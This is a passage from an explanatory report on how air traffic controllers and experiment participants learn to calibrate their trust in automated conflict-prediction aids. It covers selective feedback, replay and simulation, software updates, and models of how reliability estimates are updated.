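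The result may also come too late for the controller to compare it with the forecast. A 15-minute forecast for an airliner at cruising speed covers about 120 miles, and by then the aircraft may be in another controller's sector. The next controller sees where it went but may never have seen the forecast. Even if the aircraft is still in the same sector, the first controller has spent 15 minutes handling other traffic and may have forgotten the forecast.

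A single outcome is also weak evidence of a predictor's accuracy. In the earlier example of a 15-degree turn, the chance of a loss of separation was 6% with an accurate predictor and 21% with a poor one. If a controller gave ten such turns and never corrected them, all ten would end safely 54% of the time with the accurate predictor and 9% of the time with the poor one. Ten safe results would therefore suggest that the predictor was accurate but would not prove it, and no controller would leave such turns uncorrected just to gather this evidence.

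False alerts may also result from missing data rather than a poor predictor. Near Dallas/Fort Worth, controllers gave altitude clearances by voice and usually did not enter them into the computer. The best algorithm gave nearly 23 false alerts an hour without those altitudes, 18 of them connected with aircraft levelling off, and two an hour with them. Tang and colleagues had to infer the altitudes from where each aircraft later levelled off, so the lower figure shows what complete entries might achieve rather than what the controllers would have experienced. A controller who saw the 23 alerts might conclude that the software cannot predict climbs, when in fact the cleared altitudes had not been entered.

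### How people fill in missing outcomes

Psychologists have studied learning from selective feedback, where people learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions. An employer, for example, sees how the people she hires perform but not how the rejected applicants would have done. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) tested this kind of learning with a computer task, and *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) gives the details. Sixty-four people used four clues to predict which companies would make a profit, and half of the companies did. One group learned the result for every company, and the other only for the companies it selected. In a later test without feedback, the first group selected 52% of companies and the second selected 33%.

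Ghaffarzadegan explains the difference with a simple simulation. A person accepts an option if it looks good enough, meaning that its apparent quality, x, exceeds a threshold. After an error, the threshold moves part of the way towards x:

change in threshold = (x − threshold) / τ

Here τ sets how slowly the person learns. The threshold rises after a wrong acceptance and should fall after a wrong rejection. But if people get no feedback on the options they reject and assume they were right to reject them, the threshold only rises. For a what-if probe, the model predicts that controllers will become too reluctant to accept the probe's options, because they see when a climb they accepted goes badly but don't find out when one they refused would have been fine.

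Elwin and colleagues found, however, that selective feedback did not impair performance overall. The total number of errors need not rise, because a stricter threshold replaces some wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. The group with selective feedback also had twice as many practice trials. The effect also depends on the base rate. In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) found that people who got feedback only after positive decisions made too few of them when 50% or 80% of cases were positive, but not when 20% were. Most clearances that a controller bothers to test are probably safe, which is closer to the 80% condition. None of these experiments used controllers, who can often judge an option from the traffic itself.

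People can also be too cautious about trusting one another. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's *Why So Cynical?* (2010), participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game with money. They greatly underestimated how many were trustworthy. Participants who learned whether each stranger was trustworthy became less cynical than those who learned this only about the strangers they had trusted.

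Prevented conflicts could either raise or lower a controller's trust. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) reports three experiments with results consistent with people remembering a missing outcome as the one they thought most likely. If so, a controller who trusts the tool would remember 20 prevented conflicts as correct alerts, while a sceptical colleague would remember the same 20 as false alarms. Both would become more certain of their opinion without learning whether the alerts were correct. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research by Lu and Yin in which people with limited feedback used rules of thumb that led to both over- and under-reliance.

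People may judge an AI's advice badly when they never see whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and assistants that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants did not learn to discount the bad assistant. The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students choosing between two options got only 47% right. Controllers know their sectors well enough to recognise some bad advice at once, but their expertise helps less with a forecast that depends on an aircraft's unknown weight.

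### Recovering the missing outcomes

Conformance monitoring can give feedback within minutes. The software compares an aircraft's position with its cleared route or level and warns the controller if the aircraft strays. Controllers at the West African centre use both route and level monitors to anticipate conflicts, according to *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024). A warning means that any forecast based on the cleared route or level is now doubtful.

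Controllers can infer less from the absence of a warning, because an aircraft can conform to its route while running four miles behind its forecast. Tang and colleagues counted an aircraft as conforming if it was within half a mile of the centre of its route. Monitors also produce false alerts. *Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems*, a list of aviation hazards from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, includes controllers ignoring accurate conformance alerts after too many false ones, and missing a deviation because the monitor gave no alert.

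Replaying recorded traffic can reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time. A centre runs the tool on past traffic and compares each forecast with what the aircraft then did, which also catches small errors, such as a pair forecast to pass 20 miles apart that passed at 16. Data is plentiful, since Pepper and colleagues have records of more than 20 million flights from 2016 onwards. But replay can test a forecast only up to the moment when a controller changed the plan, and the flights that controllers left alone are mostly the easy ones. If controllers usually act five minutes before a predicted conflict, the records contain few cases where a ten-minute forecast of a serious conflict can be checked to the end.

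Actual losses of separation partly fill that gap, because they often happen when nobody intervenes in time. Tang and colleagues replayed 70 of them from 2007 to 2009. In 66, the controller either did nothing or acted only after the aircraft were too close. All three algorithms they compared had detected every case by the time separation was lost, with average warnings of 38 to 44 seconds, but in 15 cases all three gave less than 15 seconds' warning. Such records are a good test for late alerts, but they contain no information about false alerts and over-represent situations that controllers also misjudged.

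Simulation is the only substitute for observing an option that nobody flew. Pepper and colleagues' digital twin can start a sector from its real traffic, let the user give different clearances, and replay the surrounding traffic from the records. It runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so simulating the ten minutes after a rejected climb would take about 12 seconds. A centre could simulate each rejected climb many times with different climb rates and report, for instance, that the climb would have been safe in 930 of 1,000 runs.

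However, this result is still a prediction. When the researchers reproduced NATS training exercises in the twin, instructors suggested that height errors below 500 feet would barely affect the conflicts. If the twin's average error in the descent rate of real 737-800s persisted, the height error would exceed 500 feet in under a minute. The replayed traffic also cannot react to the new clearance, as real pilots and neighbouring controllers might. The most serious problem is that if the simulator and the tool share a predictor that overestimates climb rates, the tool's mistaken predictions will look correct. A fair check needs a separate predictor, or at least one that has accurately predicted similar climbs by real aircraft.

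### What a software update does to experience

Everything a controller has learned about a tool concerns the version she used. A new version may be more accurate on average and still fail where the old one was dependable. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

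The tool in the earlier example was right for 490 of 500 flights in cruise and 140 of 200 in descent. Suppose an update is right for 465 in cruise and 185 in descent. Its overall reliability rises from 90% to 93%, and if 595 of the old version's 630 correct predictions are still correct, the compatibility score is 94%. But reliability has dropped from 98% to 93% in cruise and risen from 70% to 92.5% in descent. A controller who had learned the old figure for each phase now trusts the tool too much in cruise and far too little in descent. A colleague who always expected 90% is now within 3 percentage points of the correct figure in both phases.

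Replacing BADA with Project Bluebird's learned climb model would make predictions near the top of the climb far more accurate for the Airbus A330-300 but less accurate for the Embraer 190.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with an online game. Paid workers sorted objects with an AI assistant that was right 80% of the time and made its errors on a recognisable type of object, such as blue squares. They could accept its answer, or give up the chance of a reward to get an answer that was certain to be right. One error cost as much as four correct answers earned, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average, and workers had to learn when the assistant failed. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Teams did worse than those that had kept the old version when the update introduced new kinds of error, and better when it only removed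 errors.

The workers saw the result of every choice and could relearn the pattern fairly quickly. A controller who sees only a selected fraction of outcomes would take longer, and may not realise there is anything to relearn. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse.

In Bansal and colleagues' tests on medical, credit and criminal justice data, retrained models kept between 40% and 76% of their predecessors' correct answers. A typical operational update would probably keep more, because the old models in these tests had learned from 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000. Developers can also penalise a new model during training for errors the old one did not make, and the researchers found that this could preserve more of the old model's correct answers with little loss of accuracy,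 up to a point. The effects of an update are easier to contain in a physical model, where new BADA data for one aircraft type need not change the predictions for any other, whereas retraining a neural network can change all of them.

A centre can estimate how much of the old version's record applies to the new one by running both on the same recorded traffic and counting how often their answers differ. The comparison can include prevented conflicts and rejected options because it doesn't require knowing which answer was right. If the two versions disagree on 1% of cases of some kind, their reliability for that kind of case can differ by at most one percentage point. The centre would have to compare the aircraft pairs that either version flags as conflicts separately, because when only 1 pair in 50 is a true conflict, two versions could agree on 98% of all pairs and still disagree about every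 conflict.

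## How people learn a tool's reliability from repeated feedback

In a laboratory, experimenters can tell people whether each piece of advice was right, including when they would not find out at work. People's estimates of a tool's reliability then show how well they can judge it with complete feedback. The most detailed evidence comes from students who classified ships.

### Judging an aid that classifies ships

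Jack Hutchinson and colleagues ran three experiments with undergraduates at the University of Western Australia. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, later reanalysed the answers of 240 of the 260 students, leaving out 20 who did not seem to be engaging with the ratings. Each student looked at a sea chart on which small white circles stood for vessels, and went through the same steps for every vessel:

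1. The student classified it as one of six types, such as a cargo vessel, by applying a set of rules, and rated their confidence in the choice.
2. An automated aid recommended a classification, which the student accepted or rejected.
3. The screen showed the right answer, and so whether the student and the aid had been right.
4. The student moved a slider between 0 and 100 to answer the question "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?"

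The answer to the last question is perceived reliability, in the same units as the aid's actual record. The aid's true reliability changed without warning in seven of the eight conditions:

| Condition | Ships 1–40 | Ships 41–80 | Ships 81–120 | Ships 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High start | 90% | 75% | 75% | – |
| Low start | 60% | 75% | 75% | – |
| Constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Alternating, high first | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
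| Alternating, low first | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. They also rose after a correct classification and fell after an error.

Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, report the experiments in which the aid's reliability alternated or dropped. Students who had been through a period of low reliability gave lower estimates of the aid's reliability even after it had become reliable again. They were more likely to accept advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classifications. After a period of low reliability, however, their acceptance rates matched their estimates less closely.

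The swings after each outcome didn't make sense for this aid. In the drop conditions, a 90% reliable aid made exactly one error in each block of ten ships. After that error, the aid was certain to be right for the rest of the block, so a student who had noticed the pattern would have raised their estimate.

### Three rules for learning from outcomes

A person who thinks that a tool's reliability never changes should simply count. This is Bayesian learning in its plainest form:

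estimate = (prior successes + successes seen) / (all prior cases + all cases seen)

The prior cases are imaginary and represent what the person believed at the start. Someone who expects 78% reliability, as firmly as if they had already seen 100 cases, begins with 78 successes and 22 failures. Every outcome counts equally, however old, so the estimate adjusts slowly when the aid's reliability changes. In the condition that alternated from a high start, the aid was correct on 38 of the first 40 ships and 22 of the next 40. A student who began with no opinion and counted would have estimated 75% at the end of the second phase, although the aid had been only 55% reliable in that phase.

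The delta rule instead adjusts the latest estimate by a fixed share of the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for correct advice and 0 for an error. The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1. Each outcome counts (1 − α) times as much as the one after it, so older outcomes count less. An outcome loses half its weight after 23 more outcomes if the rate is 0.03, and more than half after two if the rate is 0.35.

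A two-speed version runs a slow and a fast delta rule at the same time. The person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, because a large gap suggests that something has changed.

Suppose a student starts with both estimates at 0.78, a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.31. These are the average values that Strickland and colleagues estimated for the high-start condition. After one error, the slow estimate is 0.78 − 0.03 × 0.78 = 0.757 and the fast one is 0.78 − 0.35 × 0.78 = 0.507. The gap of 0.25 is below the threshold, so the student reports the slow estimate, 76%. A second error widens the gap to 0.40, and the student reports the fast estimate, 33%. One correct answer then narrows the gap to 0.18, and the student reports the slow estimate again, now 74%.

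| | Start | After one error | After a second error | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian counting from 78 and 22 | 78% | 77% | 76% | 77% |
| Ordinary delta rule, rate 0.1 | 78% | 70% | 63% | 67% |
| Slow estimate | 78% | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Fast estimate | 78% | 51% | 33% | 56% |
| Two-speed report | 78% | 76% | 33% | 74% |

The order of events matters a great deal under the two-speed rule, whereas counting gives 77% in every order. Under the two-speed rule, the student ends at 74% if the success comes between the two errors, which keeps the gap just below the threshold, but at 36% if the success comes first.

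Counting changes the estimate slowly here mainly because the example assumes 100 prior cases. With a prior worth only ten cases, two errors would lower the estimate from 78% to 65%. But anyone who keeps counting eventually accumulates hundreds of cases, and then two errors barely change the estimate.

### Which rule fits the students

Strickland and colleagues fitted these three rules, four other learning models and a baseline with no learning to each student's series of answers. They ranked the models by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. The two-speed rule came first in seven of the eight conditions. In the other, where reliability alternated from a low start, it came second to a model in which people recall a single past outcome, usually a recent one. Excluding one student with an unusual pattern of answers put the two-speed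 rule first there too.

The ordinary delta rule often came second. It has only one learning rate, and a rate low enough to follow the gradual drift in the estimates made the swings after each outcome too small, while a rate high enough to match the swings fit the drift poorly. Bayesian counting did poorly because it cannot produce large swings once many cases have built up.

The worked example does not represent a typical student, because its parameters are group averages and a rule with a threshold is very sensitive to them. In the medium-drop condition, the averages were a starting value of 0.80, rates of 0.02 and 0.11, and a threshold of 0.15. With those values, the report stays at 77% after two errors in a row and falls to 56% after a third. Individual answers also varied widely around the rule's predictions, with a standard deviation of 10 to 21 percentage points.

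Students also differed in how they learned. For 83% of them, one of the models was clearly the best fit. The two-speed and ordinary delta rules together best described 26% to 61% of these students, depending on the condition. Others seemed to leave their estimate alone until it looked badly wrong and then change it in one step. Strickland and colleagues report that 7% to 47% were best described as not learning at all, with the highest figure in the small-drop condition. A student in that condition who answered 85% every time would have been right on average over the 160 ships. Some of the other non-learners may not have been trying.

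People's trust ratings seem to vary in a similar way. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorts people into types by how their trust changes over time, including some whose trust doesn't follow a Bayesian pattern. It predicts a person's type from their characteristics with 70% accuracy.

### Learning when to believe a tool

In the ship experiments, the aid's errors had nothing to do with the kind of ship, so the students could learn only its overall reliability. A controller also needs to tell which predictions are likely to be right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones by the confidence it displays. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and a confidence figure. Participants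 judged whether the AI was right and then found out whether it was. The colours were equally common, so only the confidence figure could help them judge. The AI was right half the time.

Some participants worked with an overconfident AI, others with an underconfident one, and one group with a reversed AI, whose high confidence meant that it was probably wrong. Between the first ten and the last ten of the 50 trials, accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI, from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one, and from 42% to 69% with the reversed one. By the end, 44% of the group with the reversed AI had not learned the pattern, compared with under 15% of each of the other groups.

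Li and Steyvers describe a participant's belief with two numbers, which a delta rule adjusts after each outcome:

log-odds of being right = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Raising b increases trust at every confidence level, while w sets how much the displayed confidence affects trust. Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69, so they expected an AI that displayed 50% to be right about 65% of the time, and one that displayed 30% to be right about half the time. To learn to use the reversed AI, they needed a negative w. Those who failed ended with w near zero, meaning they effectively ignored the displayed confidence.

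A controller who has learned that predictions marked "95% certain" are right about 70% of the time on descents has made the same kind of correction. The experiment suggests that people can learn this quickly, since the median participant finished in nine minutes. But the experiment's confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal judge would have scored 97%, and few operational displays are likely to be that informative.

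### Trust ratings that did not follow reliability

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), at Dalhousie University in Canada, also changed an aid's reliability by a large amount, but found no change in trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people recruited online judged whether a picture made of small squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. Participants answered, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, in steps of ten points. Participants never found out which answers were right.

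Every ten pictures, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". The ratings of the 80 people in the analysis did not change over the six blocks or differ between the two groups. Yet when people disagreed with the aid, those in the first group tended to switch to its answer more often over time, and those in the second group less often.

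Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, ran a similar experiment with 80 people, this time showing the right answer after each of the 300 pictures. The researchers expected trust to follow the aid's reliability, but it stayed flat again. Unlike in the earlier experiment, people who had started with the perfect aid reported higher trust throughout.

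The two-speed rule cannot explain this result if trust is just an estimate of reliability. With a rate of 0.03 and a start of 78%, even the slow estimate would on average finish near 97% in the group whose aid improved and near 53% in the group whose aid got worse. But people who had just spent 50 pictures with an aid no better than chance reported more trust than people whose aid had just got every answer right.

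Holland and Neyedli report 452 degrees of freedom for a comparison between two groups totalling 80 people. Degrees of freedom reflect the number of independent observations, so the analysis seems to have treated each person's blocks as if they came from different people. That would make the difference between the groups look more certain than it is and make a real change within each person harder to detect.

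Holland and Neyedli also found that people answered more accurately when the aid was more reliable, and they infer that participants were relying on it complacently. But accuracy alone does not show how reliance changed. Someone who follows the aid on 60% of pictures, however reliable it is, and is right on 60% of the others will score 84% with a perfect aid and 54% with one that is right half the time.

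The switching measure in the 2024 experiment has a related weakness, because people could switch more often with the better aid without having noticed that it was better. Anyone who disagrees with a perfect aid is wrong and probably often unsure, whereas someone who disagrees with a poor aid may well be right and feel sure of it.

### The question, the task or the first impression

The students forecast the next outcome, whereas the participants in the colour task rated a general statement. A forecast has a right answer, and the next ship helps to show what it is. But a person can reasonably agree that they "can trust" an aid at both 75% and 95% reliability. Similarly, the retired controllers in Hunt's simulation gave favourable ratings through most changes in the size of the tool's errors.

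People often leave forecasts unchanged too, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation. *The Belief Update Gate* reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people used AI answers for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, they learned whether the AI was right and then estimated its future correctness. They left the estimate unchanged in 67.3% of cases, and were more likely to change it when the outcome was further from what they expected. When estimates did change, they followed the Bayesian benchmark closely, with a slope of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Over all trials, the slope was only 0.49.

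Someone who left their estimate of the AI's accuracy unchanged may have learned nothing, or may have thought a two-point change wasn't worth entering. People who never changed their estimates ended each task about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, on average, compared with 21 points for everyone else, so they weren't simply right from the start.

The slider's starting position may also affect people's answers. In the ship experiments it returned to 50 after every ship, so students had to choose a new figure each time. Strickland and colleagues note that a slider left at the previous answer can discourage small changes, because leaving it there takes no effort. However, resetting it may pull answers towards 50.

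Trust ratings can change if a failure is obvious enough. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 drivers watch videos in a simulated car that steered itself. Twice in one drive, the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The researchers asked the drivers eight times per drive, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" Trust fell immediately after the failures and later recovered fully.

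That question was about the present moment, and the swerve was too obvious to miss. In the colour task, a ten-point step meant only five more or five fewer errors among 50 pictures. People are poor at noticing changes of this size. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses reports from 60 people whose aid sometimes lost five or ten points of reliability without warning. They reported a failure more often when the loss was larger and when they had longer to watch. When the loss was small, they were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90% reliability than at 75%.

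Small steps could delay a change in trust, but they cannot explain why trust did not change over the whole experiment, because one block contained 25 errors and another contained none. In the 2025 version, participants saw every error.

A lasting first impression fits the 2025 ratings better. It also explains why the groups differed in that experiment but not in the one without feedback, because people could form a good or bad first impression only if they could tell whether the aid was right. But results from other studies conflict on whether early failures do more harm than late ones. In Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, failures near the start and near the end of the drive had the same effect. They describe one earlier study in which late failures did more harm and another in which early failures did.

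Ebinger and colleagues attribute the conflict to how trust was measured. A questionnaire at the end of the session overstates the effect of a late failure, because people answer it before their trust has recovered. A total of all the ratings during the session understates the effect, because few ratings come after the failure.

The most likely explanation for the whole pattern is that people hold two opinions about an aid. One is a rough estimate of how often it is right, which they update as they see the aid succeed or fail. The other is a more stable view of whether it is the kind of aid they can trust, and early experience affects this view more than it affects the estimate. An experiment could test this directly by asking the same people, after the same outcomes, how often the aid is right and whether they trust it.

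### Losing trust and regaining it

Researchers often find that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. Yang (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found this in trust ratings given after individual interactions. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* calls this negativity bias. It also reports, from the same line of work, that people's trust at one moment is close to their trust just before, and that it stabilizes as they become familiar with a system.

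Some of this asymmetry can be explained without a special bias against errors, because under the delta rule the estimate changes in proportion to the surprise. When people estimate a tool's reliability at 78%, an error is a surprise of 0.78 and a success a surprise of 0.22, so the error moves the estimate about three and a half times as far. The ratio grows as the estimate rises, reaching 19 to 1 at 95%.

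A long run of successes could make the reaction to an error even sharper. With the parameters from the worked example, about 100 correct answers in a row would bring the slow estimate to 99%. A single error would then push the gap just past the threshold, and the reported figure would drop to 65%. This result depends on a very narrow margin and is only a prediction of the model, since none of the ship conditions had such a long perfect run.

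A single error can damage trust. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, 294 people received investment advice over several rounds. Those who got one piece of inaccurate advice in the second round lost trust sharply and became less willing to rely on the adviser, compared with those whose advice stayed accurate.

If nothing else goes wrong, the delta rule implies a steady recovery. If someone's slow estimate is 90% when a tool drops to 50% reliability for 40 outcomes and then returns to 90%, their estimate falls to about 62%. It recovers to about 82% after 40 more outcomes, and to within three points of 90% after 80. This gradual recovery would account for at least part of the lasting damage that Hutchinson and colleagues found after a bad spell.

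People also differ in how much they trust a tool at first. Jones and colleagues found that participants relied heavily on AI assistants from the first conversations, kept trusting the good ones, and became more sceptical only once feedback showed that the advice was wrong. By contrast, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people underestimated imperfect aids, perhaps because they expected automation to be perfect and overreacted to its errors. Both could happen in the same control room, with controllers trusting a new tool too much until they see it make errors and too little afterwards.

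### What carries over to controllers

Professionals may learn a tool's reliability no better than students do. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases with AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points. Their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the series, and in one of the two sets of cases it did not fall.

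The participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they rated the wrong recommendations lower before seeing the correct answers. But they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The true share may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. The participants came from an online panel and reported their own qualifications, so the study is only a rough guide to clinicians, let alone controllers.

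Controllers probably learn more slowly than the students in the ship experiments, who saw a clear outcome every time, within moments. At a slow learning rate of 0.03, a person needs 23 outcomes to move their estimate halfway from its old value to the tool's new reliability. A controller who sees two clear outcomes a shift for descending turboprops would need about 12 shifts to do that. Separate estimates for each kind of traffic are better calibrated in principle, but each is based on fewer cases.

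Feedback in a control room also arrives minutes after the forecast. In the ship, dot, colour and clinical experiments, feedback came immediately after the answer, so they don't show how much a ten-minute delay weakens learning.

Workload could also bias controllers' estimates of a tool's reliability. The students had only one task, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop updating their estimates to save effort. If controllers do this, they will learn about a tool mainly in quiet periods, when its errors are less likely to show.

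Strong reactions to recent errors may serve controllers better than they served the students, because prediction errors often share a cause. When the wind forecast is wrong, a tool's predictions may be wrong for one aircraft after another for hours, so two failures in a row are a good reason to doubt the next prediction. The same reaction is a mistake if the two errors occurred because both aircraft happened to be unusually heavy. People may also decide too quickly whether errors share a cause. In a virtual-reality experiment, *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence.

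Unlike most participants in these studies, controllers can often judge the traffic for themselves. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports that people can partly track an adviser's accuracy without feedback by noticing whether the adviser agrees with them when they feel sure. A controller can use this method for two aircraft in level flight. It works less well for a climb that depends on an unknown weight, and it fails when she and the software make the same mistake, such as relying on the same incorrect wind data.

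Experience may also make people's estimates of a tool's reliability harder to shift. No student saw more than 160 pieces of advice, while a controller may see thousands of predictions. Strickland and colleagues expect experts to hold a firmer opinion and revise it in occasional steps, after a notable event or signs of a serious problem. Such a controller would not lose trust over a run of chance errors but would be slow to notice a modest drop in accuracy after a software update.

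A centre can influence how reliable controllers initially expect a tool to be. In the three drop conditions, the experimenters told students beforehand that the aid had been right 90% of the time. These students' fitted starting estimates averaged between 77% and 84%, compared with 58% to 78% in the five conditions without that information. The students evidently took the stated record into account but discounted it before seeing the aid classify any ships.

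## How correct and incorrect advice changes conflict decisions

People's beliefs about a tool affect safety only through the decisions they make with it. Before leading the reanalysis of the ship experiments, Luke Strickland measured how an imperfect aid changes people's judgements about whether two aircraft will conflict.

### 2,400 decisions about pairs of aircraft

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) tested 24 students and other volunteers in Western Australia, with an average age of 22. Each trial showed two aircraft at 37,000 feet flying towards a point where their paths crossed at right angles. Participants had eight seconds to press a key for "conflict" or "no conflict". The aircraft would pass within 1.5 nautical miles of each other in the real conflicts and 8.5 to 10 miles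 apart in the other trials, so no pair came near the five-mile borderline between the two.

Each person made 1,200 decisions alone and 1,200 with an aid that displayed its advice beside both aircraft. The aid was wrong on one randomly chosen trial in every ten. Participants knew that it was imperfect and that accepting wrong advice carried a much larger penalty than rejecting correct advice. A correct decision earned one bonus point, rejecting correct advice lost one, and accepting wrong advice lost nine. A person who always agreed with the aid would have gained 540 points and lost 540 in each block of 600 trials, and so earned no bonus.

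| Advice | Accuracy with the aid | Accuracy alone on matched pairs | Time with the aid | Time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 89% | 2.08 seconds | 2.03 seconds |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 seconds | 2.02 seconds |

The times are averages for correct answers. Correct advice made people more accurate but not faster. Wrong advice made them less accurate, and slower even when they got the answer right.

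Because the aid was usually right, overall accuracy with it was about 92%, slightly better than the person alone (89%) or the aid alone (90%). In 1,000 decisions, a person working alone would make about 110 errors and a person with the aid about 81, but 27 of those 81 would fall among the 100 cases where the aid was wrong. A centre that looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement and could overlook how much worse people had become at catching the conflicts the aid missed.

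The participants who gained the most accuracy from correct advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79. This suggests that they differed mainly in how much weight they gave the aid's advice, and less in how well they could tell whether it was right. Their answers to a trust questionnaire were not significantly related to either the gains or the losses, though with 24 people only a strong relationship would have shown up.

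### How advice enters the decision

Strickland and colleagues studied how the advice affected decisions by fitting an evidence accumulation model, in which evidence for each possible answer builds up until one answer reaches a threshold and is chosen.

1. The person builds up two running totals of evidence, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict".
2. Each total starts at a low level and rises at a steady rate. Both the starting level and the rate vary randomly from trial to trial.
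3. The first total to reach its threshold determines the answer. A cautious person sets higher thresholds, which makes their answers slower and more accurate.
4. What the person sees of the traffic speeds up the total for the answer it supports, which is called excitation, and slows down the total for the other answer, which is called inhibition. Advice can also have either effect.

The time taken to answer is:

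response time = (threshold − starting level) / rate + time to see the display and press the key

An example with invented numbers shows how response times can distinguish excitation from inhibition. Two aircraft are in conflict. Each total has to rise by 8 units. Without advice, the rates average 5 units a second for "conflict" and 3 for "no conflict". Both rates vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. The advice changes one of the rates by 1 unit a second.

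| Advice and its effect | Rate for "conflict" | Rate for "no conflict" | Correct answer wins | Time for "conflict" to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5 | 3 | 92% | 1.6 seconds |
| Correct, by inhibition | 5 | 2 | 98% | 1.6 seconds |
| Wrong, by inhibition | 4 | 3 | 76% | 2.0 seconds |
| Correct, by excitation | 6 | 3 | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Wrong, by excitation | 5 | 4 | 76% | 1.6 seconds |

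Inhibition and excitation have the same effect on accuracy here, but they affect response times differently. In the experiment, correct advice did not speed up correct answers and wrong advice delayed them, as expected if advice works by inhibition. The fitted model included both effects, but inhibition was much larger. Participants barely changed their thresholds when they had the aid. There was no support for a version of the model in which the advice gave one answer a head start.

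Inhibition cannot produce an answer by itself. If a participant had not looked at the aircraft, advice that inhibited "no conflict" would not raise the total for "conflict", whereas excitation would keep raising it until it reached the threshold. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people use inhibition because it lets them benefit from the aid without leaving the decision to it. They add that people might behave differently if accepting bad advice had only minor consequences, or if they knew the aid was more accurate than they were.

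The clear-cut pairs probably made wrong advice easier to resist. Suppose the traffic in a closer case gave weaker evidence, so that the rates without advice were 4.5 and 3.5. Accuracy without advice would then be 76%, and wrong advice of the same strength would reduce it to 50%, a loss of 26 percentage points instead of 16. If the model holds for controllers, a tool that wrongly shows "no conflict" reduces accuracy most in the cases they already find difficult.

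The extra half-second would matter little to controllers, who usually have minutes to act. The loss of accuracy matters more, although controllers could reduce it by measuring the distance on the screen or looking again a minute later, which the participants could not do.

### When the aid is right 75% or 95% of the time

In a follow-up experiment, *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) used a similar conflict detection task with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. Both aids helped when they were right and caused errors when they were wrong. As before, participants who answered correctly despite wrong advice took longer than they did unaided. The 75% aid had smaller effects on choices and response times, and participants trusted it less.

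Participants also seemed to use the two aids differently. They treated the 75% aid mainly as an adviser, but with the 95% aid they accumulated evidence directly from the advice. This process, excitation, played only a small part in the 2021 experiment. A "no conflict" display would then push a person towards that answer whatever the traffic looked like.

People who accumulated more evidence directly from the advice also reported more trust in the aid. Strickland and colleagues interpret this as a sign of how trust affects decisions. People could also have come to trust the aid because they had let it decide and had usually been right.

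A controller with calibrated trust should give more weight to a more reliable aid. But if the aid is almost always right, she will be less prepared when it is wrong. The danger is probably greatest when she is busy, because she may decide from the display before she has taken in much of the traffic.

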